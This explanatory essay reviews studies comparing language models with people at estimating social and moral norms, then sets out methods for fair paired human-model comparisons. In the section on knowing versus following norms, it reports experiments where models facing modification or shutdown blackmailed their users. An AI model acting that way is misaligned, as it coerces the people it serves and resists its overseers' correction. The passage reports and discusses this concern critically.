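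Strimling and colleagues conclude that knowing how norms relate to one another and giving well-calibrated numbers are separate abilities. Dillion and colleagues' results fit this. GPT-5's ratings correlated most strongly with people's average ratings, but Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a lower mean squared error (0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5).

Knowing a norm can mean knowing which behaviors are worse than others or knowing how acceptable each one is. Choosing between whistling and making a phone call on a bus requires only the first, while deciding whether either is acceptable also requires the second. But MAE partly measures how people use the scale from 0 to 9, and a person who says 8 where others say 7 hasn't misunderstood manners. Strimling and colleagues compared the models with individual participants only on MAE, so we don't know how many people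 the models would have beaten on correlation.

### Reading in church, mumbling at the movies

The models did very well on both measures, and the difference between 0.89 and 0.91 matters little. But one overall score can't show what kind of mistakes a model makes, and a few very strange mistakes might mean that it gets the right answers in a different way from people. The table shows how far each model's estimate was above or below the group average in six of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

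| Scenario | Group average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
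| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark the limits of what a system can learn from text without experience of the places described. For reading in church, ambiguous wording seems a better explanation. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 has been to church, yet GPT-4.5's estimate was too low and GPT-5's, at about 8, was too high. A model would guess too low if it took "reading" to mean a novel, and too high if it took it to mean scripture. Reading in class is ambiguous in the same way, and so is writing at a job interview, which could mean taking notes or answering a text message. Lack of experience also seems a poor explanation for GPT-4.5's largest error, on waving to a friend in one's own room, because the other three models barely made that error.

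The two movie scenarios look different because all four models missed in the same direction. Strimling and colleagues think that people saw mumbling as the considerate way to talk during a film, while the models relied on the word's negative connotations. The error could still come from ambiguous wording if all four models interpreted "mumbling" the same way. Suppose 60% of the panel pictured someone muttering to himself and gave it 1.3 on average, while the other 40% pictured someone whispering to a companion and gave it 8. The group average would be 4.0. GPT-4.5's actual estimate of 1.27 would then almost match the average rating for muttering but miss the group average by 2.7 points.

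A study could test this by asking people and models about "whispering to a companion during a film" instead. If the models' error disappeared, it did not come from a lack of experience of cinemas. Strimling and colleagues used one wording per scenario, so their data can't show whether the error would disappear.

Kissing at the movies is the best example for the argument that models err because they lack experience. If films and novels do make it look more welcome than it is, someone who has sat behind a kissing couple knows something that a reader of romances may not. But that is a problem with the mix of text models learn from, and enough written complaints about other cinemagoers might correct it.

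Dillion and colleagues have some evidence that unclear wording matters in general. They asked people to rate how confusing 204 moral scenarios were, including some that another team had reworded into near nonsense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". For each extra point of confusion, the model error was about half a point larger. Some of that extra error comes from the human averages, which are less certain for confusing scenarios because people disagree more about them.

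GPT-5 was good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81), but its stated confidence in its own ratings had almost no correlation with how far those ratings were from people's averages (−0.02). Strimling and colleagues called the norms task "meta-cognitive", but the word better describes this test of whether a model can judge its own accuracy.

### From a general norm to particular people

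Someone who knew every average American rating to two decimal places might still lack much of what we ordinarily call social understanding. For example, a woman talking on her phone on a bus may know that people give this behavior an average rating of 5, but it is more useful for her to notice that the man beside her has put his fingers in his ears.

General norms are a starting point for reading a particular person. If you know nothing about someone, the average is a sensible guess at how much they will mind something. A model that does well on general norms may also be good at reading individuals, but the norms study has no evidence on this because none of its questions were about a particular person.

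To predict individuals' answers, Dillion and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B seven facts about each of 16,000 people, including age, sex, religion and education, and had it answer 36 questions about family values as that person would. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.28. When the same model estimated countries' average answers, the correlation was 0.50. Seven facts don't reveal much about a person, so human guessers might have done no better, but nobody gave them the same task.

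An estimator can be accurate about every group while giving them all the same estimate. If 70% of men and 85% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, an estimate of 77% for both is within eight points of each figure, but it implies no difference between the groups when the real difference is 15 points. Amin and colleagues had found that GPT models estimated each group's judgments better than a single person did, so they ran a second test on the same 120 comments to check for this problem. For each comment, they took the real difference between two groups and the difference implied by the estimates, then calculated the correlation between the two.

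| Estimator | Men and non-binary people | Women and men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People estimating their own group | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.05 | 0.17 |

For differences between men and non-binary people, human estimates tracked the real differences significantly better than several models' estimates did, and only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human estimates. For differences between women and men, there was no significant gap between people and models, and GPT-5.1 at medium effort had a correlation of 0.34, slightly above people's. Women and non-binary people agreed so closely about most comments that there was almost no difference to detect.

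One comment called men trash, and 89% of the non-binary raters found it toxic. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that only 42% of them would find it toxic. The raters apparently objected to the hostility, whoever it was aimed at.

The human advantage is real but modest. A correlation of 0.31 is low, although the small number of non-binary raters makes the real differences noisy and would lower anyone's score. The three comparisons that Amin and colleagues single out have p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, which is not strong evidence in a study with 19 models and three pairs of groups. Men estimated for men and non-binary people for non-binary people, so each human "difference" combines the knowledge of at least two people, and a single person might not have beaten the models.

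The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies gives a clearer result. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues tested whether a model could tell in which societies people find it more acceptable. The correlation between the models' estimates and the real averages was only 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4, and no higher than 0.33 for any of the four models. The models were much better at telling which scenarios people within a single society find more acceptable.

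The two results are compatible, because much of what makes a behaviour acceptable or not is the same everywhere. Someone who gave the worldwide average for each scenario could have a high correlation within every society and know nothing about how societies differ. The models' estimates did vary between societies, but less than half as much as the real averages did. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. None of them reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had received the same Arabic questionnaire, even when the researchers asked the models in Arabic.

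For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in PNAS, Zewail, Figueroa and two colleagues asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity. They compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern remained when the researchers asked in local languages and when they used a different theory of moral values.

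The GPT models in that study, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are old, but the weak results on 90 societies come from 2025 and 2026 models. A more serious limit is that neither study used samples that represent whole countries. The moral survey ran online, where people may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours. Most respondents in the norms survey were students.

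These results show that accuracy about American averages is a poor guide to how accurate a model is about anyone else. They don't show that people understand foreign societies better than models do, as a defender of the original argument could fairly point out. Most Americans would also do badly if asked about Morocco, and neither study had people estimate other countries' averages. Atari, who co-wrote the PNAS paper, told Dolan that liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's values in predictable ways, and that the team wanted to know whether AI makes the same kind of error.

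### A test with experts' answers

The trouble may come from using ordinary people's average opinion as the correct answer. Psychologists have another kind of test, the *situational judgment test*, which describes an awkward situation and asks what one should do. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 pilot applicants on such a test.

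The test has 12 situations from working life. In one, two colleagues argue over how to do a shared task, and the options include calling in a mediator and insisting on one's own solution. The respondent picks the best and the worst of four options. Each correct choice earns a point, and mistaking the best option for the worst, or the reverse, loses one, so scores run from −24 to 24. The applicants averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, which would beat about 94% of applicants if their scores were normally distributed. ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the average applicant.

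This comparison is fairer than the original norms study because people and chatbots had the same task and neither group had supplied the correct answers. But those answers are still the opinion of a group, 109 team development consultants who rated how effective each option would be. The test's developers used the highest-rated and lowest-rated options as the best and worst answers, so the key is based on what experts think works rather than what happened in real disputes. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score means agreement with Western experts, so the chatbots may simply have absorbed a Western view of how to behave at work.

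The test is also short and not very reliable. Its developers measured a reliability between 0.44 and 0.67, which implies that chance could easily move an applicant's score by about two points, whereas each chatbot's score is an average over ten runs. And in one situation, none of the chatbots ever chose the option the experts considered best, although 59% of the applicants did.

Choosing the best option from a list is closer to social skill than estimating an average, but it is still giving advice about what someone should do. People who score higher on such tests also tend to behave more helpfully and empathetically. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that this may not hold for chatbots.

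### Knowing a norm and following it

Haggstrom makes a similar point about the norms study. He argues that a blog post by three of its authors confuses a model's knowledge of social norms with its inclination to follow them. Some people do things they know are rude, and he says the same is true of models. In some experiments, models that faced being modified or turned off blackmailed their users, and he has little doubt that they had the information that blackmail violates social norms.

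He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China, which chose its officials partly by their essays on Confucian ethics. This method rewarded candidates who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by it. The comparison closely fits the norms study, because the prompt asked the model what other people would say.

The knowledge is still useful. An assistant that doesn't know a norm can follow it only by luck, so better knowledge removes one cause of bad behaviour. Haggstrom worries about the other causes. He thinks very capable AI systems will by default know the norms without being inclined to follow them, and a test of knowledge can't detect that missing inclination.

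### Learning norms from text

Strimling and colleagues' strongest claim is against strong theories of *embodied cognition*, which hold that social understanding requires first-hand experience. A language model has no first-hand experience of social situations. If it can still estimate how acceptable Americans find 555 behaviours, with an average error of less than a point, then that kind of knowledge doesn't require such experience. One counterexample is enough to show this, regardless of how many people the model outperforms.

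GPT-4.5's errors make it unlikely that the models had simply memorised the survey's results. A model repeating the survey's averages would hardly have given 7.41 for kissing at the movies, where the average was 4.57. Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 new moral scenarios that no model could have seen in training. The models' ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the older ones, and their errors were not significantly larger.

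It is less certain that the models' knowledge comes from text alone, because developers also train chatbots on people's feedback about which answers are acceptable. Strimling and colleagues take their result to support theories in which people pick up norms from patterns around them, over theories that stress instruction and social feedback. But a model that has received a lot of feedback is weak evidence for the first kind of theory. Testing models before this stage of training, as Amin and colleagues did for toxic comments, would better show how much of the knowledge comes from text.

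The text the models learned from was also written by people with first-hand experience of social situations, such as riding in elevators. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that moderate theories of embodiment allow for this, because a learner can acquire social knowledge from other people's descriptions of their experience. The result is therefore evidence against the view that every learner needs first-hand experience, but not against the view that someone had to have it first. It also doesn't show how people learn norms, since most children know not to shout in church before they can read.

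## How to make a fair paired comparison

Giving people and models the same question removes the largest flaw in the original norms study, but the comparison can still be unfair in smaller ways. For example, researchers may score each person against an average that includes that person's own ratings, or let the model answer each item several times. Most of these problems are easy to fix if researchers plan for them before collecting data.

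### Choosing the claim and the baseline

The claims "better than a typical person" and "better than a crowd" need different baselines. To test the first, researchers need separate scores for many individuals and should compare the model with the median, because the mean can mislead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the people's mean of 60 but scores lower than two of the three people.

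To test the claim about a crowd, researchers average several people's answers before scoring them and report the number needed to beat.

Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model look good by comparing it with careless or unqualified people. They recommend always reporting how well the people agreed with one another, so that readers can judge how strong the comparison group was.

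### The four-cell design

There are two kinds of respondent (people and models) and two questions (own rating and estimate of the average), which makes four combinations. A complete study measures the error in all four. Here is an invented result:

| MAE | Own rating | Estimate of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A study designed like the original norms study would measure only the error in people's own ratings (1.6) and in the model's estimates (0.7), and would find a gap of 0.9 points. In the full table, people's error falls from 1.6 to 1.1 when they estimate the average, so 0.5 points of the gap come from asking people and the model different questions. The other 0.4 points remain when both estimate the average, and only this part is evidence that the model knows the norms better.

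If people's estimates had an MAE of 0.7, the whole gap would come from the question. If they had an MAE of 0.5, people would know the norms better than the model does. The gap in the two-cell study would be 0.9 points in all of these cases.

We could also start by comparing the model's own ratings with people's own ratings. The model's are 0.7 points closer to the average, and asking it for estimates instead brings it only another 0.2 points closer. This split differs from the other one because switching from own ratings to estimates makes more difference for people than for the model. Both splits are correct, but the 0.7 measures how much more conventional the model's own ratings are, not how well it knows other people's views.

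Amin and colleagues measured three of the four cells, leaving out the models' own ratings. Nguyen and colleagues measured all four with yes-or-no questions. The follow-up *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* provided people's estimates for everyday norms.

Ideally, the same people answer both questions, which shows how far each person's own view differs from her estimate of the average. But someone who has just rated kissing at the movies may stay close to that number when she estimates the average. Researchers can put the two questions in separate blocks, randomise which block comes first and check whether the order made a difference. With a model, they can ask each question in a separate chat.

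### Making the conditions equal

The people on the target panel should not also take the test, because their own answers would then count toward the average they are scored against. The instructions should also describe the panel to every person and model estimating its average. In the norms study, the models had to imagine "a number of people from the United States", but the panel consisted of Prolific users, more than half of them liberals. A model could therefore estimate the average American's view perfectly and still get the panel's average wrong.

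People and models need the same wording, as the guide *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) advises, and they also need the same information. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how people and models reason about others, both received the same task instructions, but only the models received a record of earlier outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that giving people a similar record would have strengthened their claims.

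People and models should use the same scale with the same number of decimals. Worked examples can help respondents learn how a panel uses the scale, so if the model gets them, people should too. Calderon and colleagues tested models on news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5. No model passed their test on these summaries until the prompt included four rated examples, and then two did. Examples might also have helped the people in the norms follow-up who kept choosing the ends of the scale.

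If researchers average five answers from a model, they should either average five from each person too or score one answer from the model and one from each person. Averaging five answers removes four-fifths of the random variance, so doing it for only one side gives that side an advantage.

People paid a flat fee have little reason to think hard about their fiftieth scenario. When people estimate the group average, researchers can pay a bonus that grows as the estimate gets closer to it. Answering 0 or 9 would then earn a smaller bonus whenever the average is near the middle. People giving their own ratings should get a flat fee, because a bonus for being close to the average would lead them to estimate the average instead.

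Attention checks should include a question about the task itself. In König-Kersting's first experiment, about half of the participants could not say afterwards whose opinion they had been asked for, and a check that only tests whether someone is reading would miss this. Researchers should set the rule for excluding people before they see any scores, since removing the least accurate participants afterwards would raise the human baseline.

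Participants may also let a chatbot answer for them, which would make the "human" scores partly a model's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which found that people and models make similar mistakes, had to consider whether chatbot use explained the similarity. Nakamura, Tan and Yean disabled copying and pasting and added several checks for bots when they had 165 online workers classify political texts for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026).

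Finally, the test should use items that the model can't have seen with their answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' ratings matched people's on 30 existing moral scenarios, but the match weakened when the researchers changed a few words. For example, people rated campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two about the same. Dillion and colleagues found no significant increase in error on their newly written scenarios, so the problem doesn't arise everywhere. New items are still the safest choice, because nobody outside the companies that make the models can check what a model learned from.

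### The smaller asymmetries in the norms study

The norms study had several of these problems. They did not all favour the models:

| Difference | Whom it favoured | Approximate effect on MAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the models could use decimals | Models | 0.07 to 0.09 points |
| The models' five answers were averaged | Models | Unknown, probably small |
| Each person's rating counted in the average | People | 0.04 points |
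| The group averages were imprecise | People | 0.05 points for GPT-4.5 |
| The models' instructions didn't describe the panel | People | Unknown, probably small |

Rounding the models' estimates removes the first difference. Strimling and colleagues didn't report how accurate a single answer was, but the invented model in the earlier example of crowds gives an idea of how much averaging helps. Its bias was 0.8 and its variance 0.05, so averaging five answers would lower its squared error only from 0.69 to 0.65. Including people's own ratings in the averages also had a small effect, bringing each person about 2.5% closer to the average.

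The imprecision of the averages matters more for an accurate estimator than for an inaccurate one. Someone who knew exactly what the average would be if every American on Prolific rated each scenario would still miss the published averages, because each of those comes from only about 40 people. With the median standard error of 0.32, her MAE would be about 0.8 × 0.32, or 0.26, and no estimator could reliably do better. The same noise adds about 0.1 to GPT-4.5's squared error. Without it, the model's MAE would have been roughly 0.63 instead of 0.68.

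These effects are all small compared with the gap of about 0.9 points between GPT-4.5 and the predicted typical participant. Correcting them would change the result much less than asking people the same question the models were asked.

### Comparing each person with the model on the same items

People often answer different items, and some items are harder than others. A paired comparison therefore compares each person with the model on exactly the items that person answered.

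Suppose a model estimates the averages for six scenarios and misses by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 points, for an overall MAE of 0.9. Four people estimate three averages each:

| Person | Scenarios | Person's MAE | Model's MAE on the same scenarios | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Ben | 4, 5, 6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Carla | 1, 3, 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
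| Dev | 2, 4, 6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | +0.8 |

In the paired comparison, the model beats Ana, who had the three easiest scenarios, and loses to Ben, who had the three hardest. Comparing everyone with the model's overall MAE of 0.9 would wrongly reverse both results, even though the share of people the model beats would still be 75%.

The model was 0.3 points more accurate on average. The standard deviation of the four gaps is 0.51, so the standard error of the mean gap is 0.51 / √4, or about 0.26. With only four people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, so the model's lead could easily be due to chance.

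Pairing also usually makes the estimate of the gap more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why for comparisons between two models. If the same questions tend to be hard for both, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation that comes from the questions. In one of the paper's examples, pairing cuts the variance by a third. The same reasoning applies to comparing a person with a model.

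The interval above accounts for the chance that other people would have done better or worse, but not for the chance that the model would have done worse on other scenarios. The model has only one final estimate per scenario, which is compared with the answer of every person who responded to that scenario. If that estimate happens to be very accurate, it counts in the model's favor in many comparisons.

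To allow for both, let P be the number of people, I the number of items and N the total number of answers. Let σ_P be the standard deviation of the gap between people, σ_I its standard deviation between items, and σ_E the remaining scatter. If everyone answers the same number of items and every item gets the same number of answers, then

variance of the mean gap ≈ σ_P²/P + σ_I²/I + σ_E²/N

Suppose 300 people all answer the same 50 items, the mean gap is 0.2 points, and the three standard deviations are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3:

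| What the interval allows for | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different people only | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Different people and different items | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.43 |

The narrow interval shows only that the model is better on these 50 items. The wide interval includes zero, so people might do better on another 50 items. Recruiting thousands more participants would barely narrow it, because the largest term depends only on the number of items.

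Researchers usually do this calculation with a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that can treat both people and items as random samples. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used one to compare people with language models on a grammar test in four languages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends the method and warns that simpler standard errors can be three or more times too small.

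The term for the individual question is easy to leave out. An early draft of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) included a term for each question's category but none for the question itself, so the analysis lost the benefit of pairing and disagreed with a direct paired test. The paper suggests comparing the standard errors with those from an unpaired analysis. If they are about the same even though the questions vary a lot, the term that pairs the answers is probably missing.

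The share of people the model outscores is still worth reporting, but it should come with the mean gap and the number of items per person, because a longer test can raise the share even if the model doesn't change.

### Leave-one-out scoring

When researchers don't have a separate target panel, they can use *leave-one-out scoring*, in which they set aside one person at a time and score both that person and the model against the average of everyone else.

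Take the five people who rated eating on a bus 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8, and a model that estimates the average at 6.5:

| Person set aside | Average of the other four | Person's distance | Model's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6.75 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

People's mean distance is now 2.0 points, up from 1.6 when their own ratings counted. With only five raters, that advantage was large.

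But leave-one-out scoring doesn't make the tasks equal. The person who answered 3 was giving her own view of eating on a bus, while the model was estimating an average, which is why the model still beats four of the five people.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues built a formal test on leave-one-out scoring. They wanted to help researchers decide whether a model can replace human *annotators*, the people who label or rate texts and images for a study. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

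1. Set aside one annotator. On each item, check whether the model or this annotator is closer to the other annotators' answers.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. A tie counts towards both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the annotator's share, because a model is cheaper. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
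4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of annotators against whom the model's result was significant. The model passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for online crowd workers. This allowance lets a model pass while doing slightly worse than the people it would replace. For example, if the model is at least as close as an expert on 50% of items and the expert is at least as close as the model on 60%, the model still wins, given enough items. The allowance makes sense for deciding whether to use a model to save money, but a win that relies on it can't support a claim that the model is better than people. To test that claim, Calderon and colleagues set the allowance to zero and score everyone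 against known correct answers.

Ties can also distort the result. Experts gave 89% of the news summaries the top rating for consistency, so a model that gave every summary the top rating would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare ratings more weight to prevent this.

Ties can greatly affect the result of a paired comparison. In *Beyond Polarization*, a study of online political discussions, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label thousands of statements as opposing a proposal, supporting it or doing neither. To check the labels, they had four graduate students label 40 of the statements. For each statement, they compared each student and the model with the average of the other three students, which made 160 comparisons. The model was closer to that average in 36, the student was closer in 10, and 114 were ties.

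Goyal and colleagues report that the model matched or beat the student in 94% of comparisons. That is correct, but the student also matched or beat the model in 78%. There were only three possible labels, and in nearly all ties the student and the model gave the same one.

The 160 comparisons are also not independent, since they involve only 40 labels from the model. Goyal and colleagues therefore also averaged the distances for each statement. The model was closer on 21 statements and the students on 4, with 15 ties. This difference is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

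The study didn't include the alternative annotator test, but its counts are enough to run it. The model beat the four students by 12 to 2, 11 to 2, 7 to 4 and 6 to 2. With no allowance, only the two largest leads are significant, so the winning rate is exactly 0.5 and the model barely passes. With the allowance of 0.15 for trained workers, the model wins against all four. The model's prompt also contained six worked examples for each proposal, while the description of the students' task mentions none, so the model may have had extra help.

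### Why the test still favours an estimate of the average

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, the best answer in their test is the mean of all annotators' ratings. A model that always gave the mean would do at least as well as every annotator on every item. The annotators can't match this by being more careful or knowledgeable, because their task is to give their own ratings.

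How much this matters depends on the items. When graduate students label whether a statement supports a proposal, they are all trying to read the same text correctly. A student who disagrees with the other three may well have misread it, so it is reasonable to treat the distance from the others as an error. But a person who rates kissing at the movies may have understood the scenario perfectly and simply mind it less than other people do. For ratings like these, leave-one-out scoring and the alternative annotator test can show that a model is close to the consensus. To show that the model estimates the average better than people do, a study has to ask people to estimate it too.

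### Scoring by agreement with individual people

Another approach is to measure how often the model agrees with each person, rather than with the group average, and compare this with how often people agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues did this with texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models classified 100 texts from each study, deciding, for instance, whether a text was an example of negative campaigning. Everyone used the same written rules, and the researchers didn't discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have joined in.

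They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

| Tasks | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The other models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The online workers agreed with the three researchers less than the models did, so using only those workers as the human baseline would have made the models look better.

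This method has a more modest target than the norms study, since the model only has to be as typical as another person. It also reduces, but doesn't remove, the advantage of giving the average answer. If people's ratings have variance σ², the expected squared difference is 2σ² between two random people and σ² between a random person and the exact average. A perfect estimate of the average therefore has half the expected squared error of another person's rating. When the target is the average itself, the same estimate has no error.

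Something similar happens with yes-or-no answers. If 70% of people say yes, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. This may be why the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other on the harder tasks, though Nakamura and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The results showed that disagreement often comes from the item. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the models agreed with a given researcher on about 89% of texts when the other two researchers agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. For one task, the team rewrote the rules to make them clearer. Agreement among the three researchers then rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too. Researchers who study norms could also test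 their scenarios for ambiguity before scoring anyone. Such a test would probably have shown that "reading in church" is ambiguous.

(One asymmetry remained. GPT-5.5 helped to write the rules and was also one of the 13 models.)

### A checklist for readers

Published comparisons often leave out details that readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmark reports, mostly for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's.

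For a study that compares people and models on social judgments, these are the main things to look for:

- **Question:** Did people and the model both give their own ratings, or both estimate the average?
- **Target:** Whose ratings make up the correct answers, and do they include the participants' own?
- **Precision:** How many ratings are behind each average, and what error would a perfect estimator have?
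- **Conditions:** Did both sides have the same instructions, examples, scale and number of attempts?
- **People:** Who were they, did they have a reason to be accurate, and did they understand the task?
- **Items:** Could the model have seen the items with their answers?
- **Pairing:** Did the researchers compare each person with the model on the same items?
- **Size:** How large is the average gap in points, and does its interval allow for both people and items?
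- **Ties:** If the study counts wins, how many comparisons were ties, and whom did they count for?
- **Claim:** Does the conclusion concern one person, a crowd or a replacement for a survey, and does the baseline match it?
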